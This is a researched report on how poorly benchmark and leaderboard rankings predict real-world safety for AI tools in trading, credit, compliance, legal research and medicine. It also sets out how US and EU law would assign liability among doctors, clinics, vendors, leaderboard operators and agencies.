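Suppose one trading system really earns five percentage points a year more than another, and chance makes the gap vary by ten points from year to year. For a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it must equal 2.8 standard errors, as in the earlier comparison of two error rates. That would take (2.8 × 10 ÷ 5)², or about 31 years. Trading results arrive quickly, but they are so noisy that a tester can learn little from a few weeks of them about which system is better.

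Some public contests also reveal little about how a model made its money. Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) calls such leaderboards tournaments, not measurement programmes, because they publish profits and losses without detailed records of how the agents operated. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the winning model nearly lost everything before it finished first.

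The software and instructions around a model may matter more than the model's rank. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that the design affected results more than the underlying model did. Wang added one rule to the prompt of a GPT-based agent, telling it to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. The share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30 percentage points, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. A firm worried about trading losses might gain more from writing a good rule than from choosing a higher-ranked model.

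### Backtests that fail over longer periods

Most trading research relies on backtests, which simulate a strategy on past prices. A backtest can cover many years, and anyone with the data can repeat it, which isn't possible with live trading. But researchers can choose a period in which the strategy does well, and a model's training data may include what happened next.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran two published AI trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months. Li and colleagues got 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They then extended the test to up to two decades, ending in 2024, and added stocks not chosen for being well known. The table compares average yearly returns with those from buying and holding the same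 shares.

| Shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Random choices, 91 stocks in all | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Recent strong performers, 84 stocks in all | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

A study of Tesla alone would have made both systems look excellent. FinAgent also earned higher returns than buy and hold on stocks that had recently performed well, but lower returns relative to risk. The systems were generally too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell, so a customer would have faced some of the heaviest losses in bad years. These results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models, so the lesson about short tests is more likely to hold for newer models than the returns are.

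Future information can leak into a backtest even when the period is chosen carefully. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when the simulation made each headline available only after the minute it was published and traded at the next opening. The profit came from headlines published after the market closed, which the first version used to trade at prices set before the news came out.

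Models can also remember the period they are tested on. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A high rank on a 2022 backtest could partly reflect this memory, which would be useless for predicting next year's prices.

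Weaknesses are common in tests of AI trading. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 75 papers and found that 51% deducted no trading costs. The median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the model might have learned about the test period in training, and 50 of these did not control for this. Zhang sells research tools in this area and used language models to code the papers, but a script checked every supporting quotation against the original text.

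### Financial knowledge, credit and compliance

*PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) gave ten models a set of financial questions and a portfolio to manage, and found that high scores on the questions did not ensure better portfolios. The question scores are still of some use to a bank that wants an assistant to answer questions about company filings, because they measure roughly that job.

There is much less evidence about unsuitable advice and unfair credit decisions. No published study appears to have ranked language models and then compared the complaints, defaults, fines or discrimination findings at the firms that used them.

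*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), by Donald Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University, suggests why a general rank might be a poor guide to fairness. The researchers gave language models real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the model to use no bias almost eliminated the racial gap in approvals, but the model and its place on any leaderboard stayed the same. Lenders would not normally state an applicant's race in the file, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often models make unfair decisions in practice.

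For compliance, the direction of a model's errors matters as well as their number. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) created 120 fictional documents about AI systems, some of them for credit scoring. Legal experts and ten language models rated how likely each system was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings had a slightly higher rank correlation with the experts' than GPT-5's did (0.842 against 0.838), but they were almost half a point too high on average, while GPT-5's were nearly neutral. A leaderboard ordered by correlation would put the more lenient model first, and a bank that relied on that ranking would be more likely to approve a system that broke the law.

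The experts also disagreed. One gave a credit-scoring document a 1, while the other two gave it a 5. Until a court or regulator rules on a real case, a high score on this benchmark means that a model agrees with a small group of people with legal training, not that its advice would keep a bank out of legal trouble.

### A benchmark of benchmarks for banks

General leaderboards were not built for banking, and a bank cannot easily test hundreds of models itself. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, proposes a compromise. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combined published scores from 452 benchmarks for 288 models. The method has four steps:

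1. It assigns each benchmark to one or more of 41 general work activities, such as analysing data or judging whether something complies with a standard.
2. It gives each benchmark a weight, which is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the best models' scores are spread, how many recent models have taken the test, and how new those models are.
3. It compares models in pairs on each benchmark and adjusts their ratings as a chess federation would, with the heavier benchmarks moving the ratings more.
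4. It averages the ratings for the activities in each of 38 areas of banking, such as payments or regulatory compliance.

Weighting tests by the spread of the leading models' scores is sensible for choosing between models because it removes tests that they all now pass, but it can also remove a test that they all fail. If the ten best models all scored 60% on a compliance exam, the spread would be zero and the exam would have no weight, even though 60% might be dangerously low.

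The benchmarks sometimes have little to do with banking. Trade banking (financing imports and exports) and wholesale trading each depend on a single activity, analysing data, so each model's scores for the two are identical. The benchmarks for that activity include school mathematics and olympiad problems. Product-specific fulfilment, an area of banking operations, depends entirely on "Assisting and Caring for Others," whose benchmarks include medical questions and a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Of the 41 activities, 17 have no public benchmark, including negotiating and resolving conflicts.

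Hudson found that the rankings stayed stable under other weighting schemes, with correlations above 0.90. Hudson also examined how far the banking rankings differed from an overall ranking and how many models had scores in each area. None of these checks compares scores with losses, complaints or errors at a bank, so the framework has no evidence that its scores predict safety in deployment.

Hudson calls a score "a screening tool, not a deployment certification." A bank can best use the framework to narrow 288 models to a handful that it can test on its own work. Hudson's case for starting with public scores is reasonable, since a bank may have to complete security checks and a data agreement before it can test a new supplier's model internally.

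### What bank supervisors expect of bought-in models

For 15 years, a letter called SR 11-7 gave US banks their supervisors' views on managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls validating vendors' products an important part of managing model risk. A bank can do the validation itself or hire someone else, and the work includes understanding the model's design and the data behind it. The guidance also describes "outcomes analysis," which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For a credit model, that means checking predicted defaults against actual ones.

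The guidance includes comparison with other models as one way to assess a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate. A bank could reasonably use a benchmark for this, but it would still be expected to check that the product suited the bank's purpose, and to keep checking once it was in use.

These expectations are weaker than they sound. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. Sullivan & Cromwell also describes the guidance's approach to validating vendor models as more streamlined than before.

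The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it covers a traditional credit-scoring formula but not the language models that most of these leaderboards rank. A bank that used a leaderboard rank to validate a chatbot would not depart from this guidance, though an examiner might still object under the general duty to operate safely.

Supervisors may fill this gap. KPMG reported that the agencies planned to request information on generative AI and agents. The OCC framework for examiners adds to ordinary model-risk management and includes human controls and independent challenge. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state attorneys general pressed Congress to go further, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

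Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reported that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of AI in retail finance in July 2026, after members of Parliament criticised regulators. The authority had previously said it planned no special rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. One of these, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to monitor whether retail customers get good outcomes. A bank that bought the top-ranked chatbot would still have to find out, under that duty, whether its customers were getting bad advice.

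### Errors in legal research tools

A legal tool is safe in use if it seldom invents authorities, causes missed deadlines or leads to wrong advice. Invented authorities have received most of the attention, partly because anyone can look up a case and find that it does not exist.

The best-known independent test is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale asked three commercial research tools and GPT-4 more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source, even a real case, that did not support its claim.

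| Tool, as tested in 2024 | Answers with a hallucination | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | About 17% | Accurate on about 65% of questions |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 17% | Incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 33% | Accurate on about 42% of questions |
| GPT-4 | About 43% | No connection to a legal database |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%, so they would tie on a leaderboard that ranked tools by that rate. But Ask Practical Law AI often failed to give a complete answer, and more than 40% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. A lawyer who considered only the answers that looked usable would therefore have encountered hallucinations about twice as often with Ask Practical Law AI.

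The commercial tools did better than GPT-4, so the study gives some support for choosing by test result. It also found errors in products whose makers had advertised them as avoiding or even eliminating invented citations. The researchers deliberately included difficult questions, some with false premises, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary legal work. The percentages are also for products from 2024, and the underlying models have since changed a great deal.

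Differences between products were smaller in a later test. In October 2025, Vals AI compared three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with human lawyers. The four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. A law firm could hardly justify choosing between the AI systems on a difference of four percentage points, and the comparison included no product from LexisNexis or from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The AI systems' lead over the lawyers is more impressive, but Vals scored written answers to research questions, not advice to clients, and did not test whether a product would warn a lawyer about an approaching deadline.

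Products built for a specialised legal task do not always beat general ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five purpose-built assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Only two consistently did better than three off-the-shelf systems. The organisers had approached about 50 companies, laboratories and individuals, and the five that agreed to take part were probably among the more confident.

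The overall score in this test combines eight measures, including speed, by multiplying them together and taking the eighth root. Virgolin and colleagues chose this method so that one serious weakness would pull the whole score down. However, it can also let speed make up for mistakes. An answer loses one point of speed for every second it takes. Two of the eight measures concern the correctness of the answer itself, and two others the correctness of its references. Consider two assistants that are equal on everything else:

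- One takes 10 seconds and scores 60% on both measures of answer correctness, which contributes 60 × 60 × 90 = 324,000.
- The other takes a minute and scores 90% on both, which contributes 90 × 90 × 40 = 324,000.

The two assistants get the same overall score, but most lawyers and their clients would wait another 50 seconds for the second one. Virgolin and colleagues also report the measures separately, so a careful buyer could avoid this problem by ignoring the overall rank.

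### Lawyers working with AI

Lawyers can catch a tool's mistakes or add their own, so a test of the tool alone may not predict the quality of their work. In a randomised study, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 60 law students complete legal tasks with and without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly.

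In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and other colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to use OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, the legal product Vincent AI, or no AI on each of six tasks. Both tools made the students considerably more productive and improved their work on most tasks. Students using o1-preview produced stronger legal analysis but also more invented material. Those using Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers, invented about as much as students working without AI.

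o1-preview would therefore rank higher for quality of analysis, and Vincent AI for avoiding invented material. The second ranking may matter more to a partner who must sign the document. The study is the closest thing in law to a test of whether a better-scoring tool leads to safer work, but two tools are too few to show how well rank predicts anything. The participants were also students writing for researchers, with no client's case at risk.

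### Court records of invented citations

Court decisions provide evidence from real legal work. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly false citations. It had 509 cases by early November 2025, the *New York Times* reported, and Charlotin was adding two or three a day.

These cases show that the problem is common and that lawyers and people representing themselves often fail to check their citations. Readers can't tell from them which product is safest, because judges often don't know or state which tool a person used. Even when they do, nobody publishes how many filings people prepared with each tool and submitted without trouble.

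Suppose ChatGPT appears in 40 decisions and a specialist legal product in ten. If people had used ChatGPT for four million filings and the specialist product for 200,000, courts would have caught an error in one of every 100,000 ChatGPT filings and one of every 20,000 specialist-product filings. The specialist product's rate of caught errors would be five times as high, even though it appears in a quarter as many decisions. Different usage figures could easily reverse that order.

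Some mistakes are also more likely to be caught than others. An opponent who can't find a cited case will quickly become suspicious, but if the case exists, someone has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Tools that search a legal database should invent fewer cases, so a larger share of their errors may be of this less visible kind. These tools could then appear in few court decisions partly because their mistakes are harder to spot.

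### How quickly errors come to light

A trading loss appears in the account the same day, even if it takes decades to tell bad luck from a bad system. Credit losses take much longer to appear. A borrower may repay for a year or two before defaulting, and by then the lender may have replaced the model that approved the loan.

Lenders also discover their mistakes only on loans they approve. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would have repaid. The lender has no repayment data on any of them, so the 900 unnecessary refusals don't lower the system's measured accuracy. An applicant might complain, or an examiner might compare approval rates between groups, but neither can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender could approve a small random sample of the people its system rejects to learn how often the system is wrong about them, but it would lose money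 on some of those loans.

In law, an error usually comes to light only if somebody has a reason to look for it. Opponents and judges check court filings, so they have a fair chance of catching invented cases. But much legal work never reaches a court. If an AI tool drafts a faulty clause in a shareholder agreement, the parties may not read it closely until they have a dispute ten years later.

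## Who is liable when a highly ranked system does harm

Suppose a clinic in California buys the AI tool ranked first on a medical leaderboard. A 61-year-old man comes in with blood in his urine but no pain. His doctor types the details into the tool, which suggests an infection test and antibiotics but leaves out an urgent referral to a urologist. The doctor follows the suggestion. Ten months later a hospital finds bladder cancer that has spread.

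The man could try to sue the doctor, the clinic, the vendor, the leaderboard's operator and a government agency that had cited the leaderboard in its guidance. No court appears to have decided a case like his, and there are few decisions on software injuries of any kind. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), found only 51 cases in which software had allegedly caused physical injury. Lawyers would therefore have to argue partly from older cases about shoes, breast implants and credit ratings.

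### The doctor and the clinic

To win a negligence claim, the man must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and injured him as a result. A court would compare his doctor with reasonably careful doctors, and expert witnesses would explain what such doctors do for a 61-year-old with painless bleeding. If they would have referred him urgently, the tool's rank would hardly excuse her, because it summarises performance on test cases and she was deciding about one patient whose symptoms she knew.

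Jurors may still give doctors some credit for following AI advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor in a fictional injury case (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI system's advice to provide standard care as more reasonable than those who rejected it. Doctors got no similar protection from rejecting advice to provide unusual care. The experiment did not mention ranks, and the man's case is harder for the doctor because the tool left out standard care.

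He must also prove that the delay caused his harm. If a prompt referral would have given him an 80% chance of a cure, he can argue that it would probably have saved him. If it would have given him only a 40% chance, the traditional rule gives him nothing for losing that chance, because he would probably not have been cured anyway. California follows that rule, while some other states compensate patients for a lost chance.

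According to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), a California law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including a doctor, from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the injury on its own. Defendants can still dispute what caused the injury and whether they could have foreseen it.

The clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, however carefully it chose the tool. The man could also argue that the choice itself was careless, and the rank matters more to this claim. The clinic might reply that every clinic in the area buys by rank. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, and a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway. (Courts usually give professional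 custom more weight when they judge a doctor's treatment.)

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose that a local trial costs the clinic $20,000 and would reveal any serious fault in how the tool handles referrals, and that such a fault would cause $400,000 of harm on average.

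- If 10% of tools have the fault, the expected harm is $40,000, so a reasonable clinic runs the trial.
- If only 4% of top-ranked tools have it, the expected harm is $16,000, and a clinic that bought the top-ranked tool could reasonably skip the trial.

Courts rarely put figures into the formula, but to use first place as evidence of reasonable care, the clinic would have to prove that highly ranked tools have fewer dangerous faults in use. The evidence for that is thin. The clinic's purchasing file could matter more. If it shows that staff cancelled a trial because the product ranked first, the man's lawyer will present that to the jury.

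### Lawyers' briefs and banks' models

Courts have punished lawyers who relied on AI for their citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court told lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite.

Lawyers are responsible for checking citations even when they use a well-regarded product. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,100 after filing a brief with false citations that nobody had checked. One of the lawyers had prepared an outline with Google Gemini and two specialist legal products from a leading publisher, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Such penalties do not compensate the client. A client who lost because of a false citation would have to sue for malpractice and usually prove that a careful lawyer would have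 won.

Bank supervisors expect banks to validate the models they buy, and customers can hold banks responsible too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons they were turned down. A lender can't meet that requirement just by citing the output of its vendor's top-ranked model.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a bank whose chatbot misled a borrower would face a similar argument.

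### The vendor's product

The injured man has a practical reason to sue the vendor as well as the clinic. In claims against health providers, California caps damages for pain and suffering at $470,000 in 2026 for a patient who survives, but the cap probably does not protect a software company.

US product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts have not settled whether software that gives advice is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. However, it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical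 tools. The clinic's software supplies information, as a book does, but a professional uses it to make a particular decision, as a pilot uses a chart.

More recent litigation has gone somewhat better for plaintiffs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies after a teenager who used its chatbot killed himself. The judge allowed the claims only to the extent that they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

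If the tool is a product, its rank could help either side. To prove that its design was defective, the man would often need to show that a safer one was feasible. The vendor would say that nothing on the market scored higher. The man could type his symptoms into lower-ranked tools and show that several recommended a urologist.

The vendor would also try to shift responsibility to the doctor. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and a software vendor might argue that the same rule applies to it. But a general instruction to verify the tool's output does little to help a doctor catch an omission, because there is no statement to verify.

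European law is about to become clearer. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. A patient in Munich would not have to prove that the vendor was careless, but would have to prove three things: a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The directive makes these easier to prove in several ways:

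- A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence if the patient has a plausible claim, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the patient shows that they are likely.
- The vendor can remain liable for defects that arise from its own later updates.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how the vendor presented the product, so it may expect more of one advertised as first for safety. In most member states, the vendor can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. First place would not prove that the defect was undiscoverable, since any urologist could have told the vendor that painless bleeding needs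 an urgent referral.

A vendor could still argue that the fault lay in the information its tool gave, not in the software. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column told readers to apply horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A court might well distinguish a printed column from software that generates advice for one patient, but none has yet had to. National law will still govern claims that a clinic was careless, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

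### Advertised accuracy

A vendor can also face legal action over what it says about its product, even if nobody is hurt. The closest case to a false leaderboard claim concerns IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software. In a December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had told trade customers its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. NIST's public results put its algorithms outside the top 100 on one measure of missed matches. The company had also advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people.

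After a 5–0 vote, the FTC reported that the final order forbids IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The NIST table was useful here because the agency could use it to check a claim that would otherwise have been hard to disprove.

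A truthful claim to have ranked first is harder to challenge, but it could still mislead. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that IntelliVision had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of the word "bias" because it had not said which one it meant. By the same reasoning, if a vendor advertises that it "ranked first for clinical safety" and clinics reasonably take this to mean that the version on sale harms fewer patients than its rivals, the vendor needs evidence for that interpretation too. The benchmark may not provide that evidence.

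In medicine, the main case concerns Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same limit. Supporting either claim at the usual 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 independent summaries and finding no such errors. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

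Pieces denied this, and the September 2024 settlement involved no payment. The company agreed either to explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent third party substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement would end after five years and that the attorney general could rescind it after one. Neither the settlement nor the public allegations established how often the software was wrong.

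The legal and financial cases involved cruder claims. DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. The company did not admit or deny the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

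The SEC (2024) took action against two investment advisers. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty after claiming that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies and trends were "about to make it big," a capability it did not have. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertising "expert AI-driven forecasts." Of all these claims, "regulated" comes closest to claiming a licence that does not exist. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

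None of the five companies had to compensate anyone for a physical injury. All the authorities objected to claims they considered false or unsupported, so the cases don't cover a vendor that accurately reports its first place and lets the clinic draw the wrong conclusion. That vendor has a much better defence.

### The leaderboard's operator

The man never saw the leaderboard and had no contact with its operator. His best argument against the operator is negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. In the leading California case, Zayda Hanberry alleged that she bought a pair of shoes because they carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal (opinion on the legal website Justia, 1969). She said that the publisher, Hearst, had received payment for the advertising and the seal, and had either not tested the shoes or tested them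 carelessly.

*McCulloch v. Ford Dealers Advertising Assn* (1991), available on Justia, recounts Hanberry's suit against Hearst, the publisher of Good Housekeeping. The magazine had promised, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones." Hanberry sued after slipping on a vinyl floor. The trial judge dismissed her claim, but the appeals court revived it, reasoning that Hearst had presented itself as having special knowledge of the product and had lent its reputation to the sale for its own profit. The court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

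Later courts kept this exception narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a reader fell ill after using tampons she had seen advertised. The court upheld the dismissal of her claim and noted that only one reported California decision had held a publisher liable for an advertised product. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), a guest was shot at a motel listed in a guidebook. His widow lost because the guidebook had rated the motel without making any claim about the safety of the neighbourhood.

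That last case seriously weakens the man's claim. If the operator published only exam scores, it never said that the tool would recognise when a patient needed a urologist. His claim would be stronger if the table had a column called "safety" or if the operator sold vendors a badge for their products. A university that publishes a free table is much less like Hearst.

The injured patient may have a claim even if he never read the ranking. Severson, a law firm, explains that California recognises one form of negligent misrepresentation for physical harm and another for false information supplied in business. The rule for physical harm can protect third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for a man despite complaints of sexual misconduct. A student he later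 molested had never seen the letters, but California's highest court let her sue the school districts that supplied them. The injured patient could argue that a clinic's reliance on a medical ranking endangers its patients in the same way. But a rank is a much vaguer assurance than a letter recommending a man for work with children, and the patient would have to prove that the rank was false or misleading.

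The clinic might try to recover the money it spent on the tool. The closest precedents for that kind of business loss involve credit ratings. US courts have often protected ratings as opinions, particularly when agencies publish them to everyone. The agencies have fared worse in court when they rated complicated products for a small group of investors. The California pension fund CalPERS put $1.3 billion into three highly rated investment vehicles that collapsed. In 2014 a state appeals court let its negligent misrepresentation claim continue, and Standard & Poor's and Moody's later settled for $125 million and $130 million.

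In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia found the rating agency Standard & Poor's liable for losses on complex notes it had rated AAA, its highest rating. Local councils in New South Wales had bought the notes and lost more than 90% of their money. The court found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. Standard & Poor's had accepted an important figure for market volatility from the bank that created the notes, without properly checking it. An appeals court upheld the result in 2014. A leaderboard operator that publishes scores that vendors calculated themselves takes a similar risk, although a court might find it less reasonable to rely on a free public table than on a commissioned rating.

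Formal certifiers have also faced long disputes over how much they had to check. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system under EU device law. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but that it had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Whether patients could claim compensation depended on national law.

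The results then differed between countries. Germany's highest civil court rejected the claim of the patient whose case had gone to the EU court. In France, lower courts disagreed, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The women had to fight for years even though the company had a legal role in approving the product. A patient suing a leaderboard operator would first have to persuade a court that the operator owed him any duty.

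### Disclaimers and public agencies

Many operators tell readers not to use their scores for clinical decisions. Such a disclaimer can be an effective defence because it makes relying on the score less reasonable. In the British case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favourable reference for a customer but said it did so "without responsibility." The advertising agency that relied on the reference lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that careless statements could create liability, but held that the disclaimer protected the bank.

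A disclaimer may not protect a leaderboard operator from liability. A 1977 British statute prevents businesses from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The Australian court did not let Standard & Poor's rely on its disclaimers. An operator also weakens its disclaimer if it invites hospitals to use its scores to decide what to buy, as MedBench's developers have done.

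An agency that cited the leaderboard would have broader protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion barred a claim by house buyers who had relied on a careless federal appraisal. The government also keeps immunity for discretionary policy choices, which could include mentioning a benchmark in guidance. California gives its public bodies similar protection against misrepresentation claims.

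Immunity is weaker when an agency ignores a specific duty. A baby, Kevan Berkovitz, contracted polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without first receiving required test data. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the claim proceed, because officials have no discretion to skip a step the law requires. An official who merely cites a leaderboard usually has no legal duty to check the scores, so the injured man would have no comparable breach to allege.

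### Why approval can block a claim

Formal approval can leave a patient with fewer rights against the manufacturer. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel was badly injured and sued under New York law. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding form of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that federal law pre-empted (overrode) his claims, because a jury verdict that the design was unsafe would have added a state requirement to those the FDA had imposed. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking state duties that match the federal ones.

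The protection depends on how thoroughly the FDA has reviewed the device. According to figures the Court cited, the agency spent about 1,200 hours on an average premarket approval and about 20 hours on a 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance because that review concerned similarity to an older device more than safety. Most AI devices have come through the same route, so even their clearance would not usually block an injury claim.

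A leaderboard rank, however high, does not pre-empt state-law claims, because it imposes no federal requirement for them to contradict. If the clinic's tool fell outside the FDA's device rules, its vendor would have avoided federal review but would also lack the defence that Medtronic had.

### Legal protection in exchange for testing

Several recent bills would give AI developers some of this protection with requirements much lighter than premarket approval. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) covers licensed professionals' use of AI for their clients. It defines an error to include a "material omission," so it would probably apply to the missing referral. State bills would instead reward developers for independent checks. The version of California's SB 813 described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) offered the most protection. The final text,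 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), offers much less. The Ohio proposal explained in Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026) falls in between. The table applies each one to the man's claim against the vendor.

| Bill | What the vendor must do | What the injured man would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish a description of the model, its tests and its instructions, and tell professionals its known limitations | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or harm caused by a failure to update this information within 30 days |
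| SB 813, March 2025 | Get the system certified by a private body that the state's attorney general has designated | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, with the April 2025 amendments | The same | Evidence that overcomes a presumption that the vendor took due care |
| Ohio HB 628 | Get the system verified for the relevant risk by a licensed private body | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a risk from the verifier, and that it caused the injury |
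| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | Nothing, although it may choose an audit | Ordinary negligence, with any audit as evidence for the jury to weigh |

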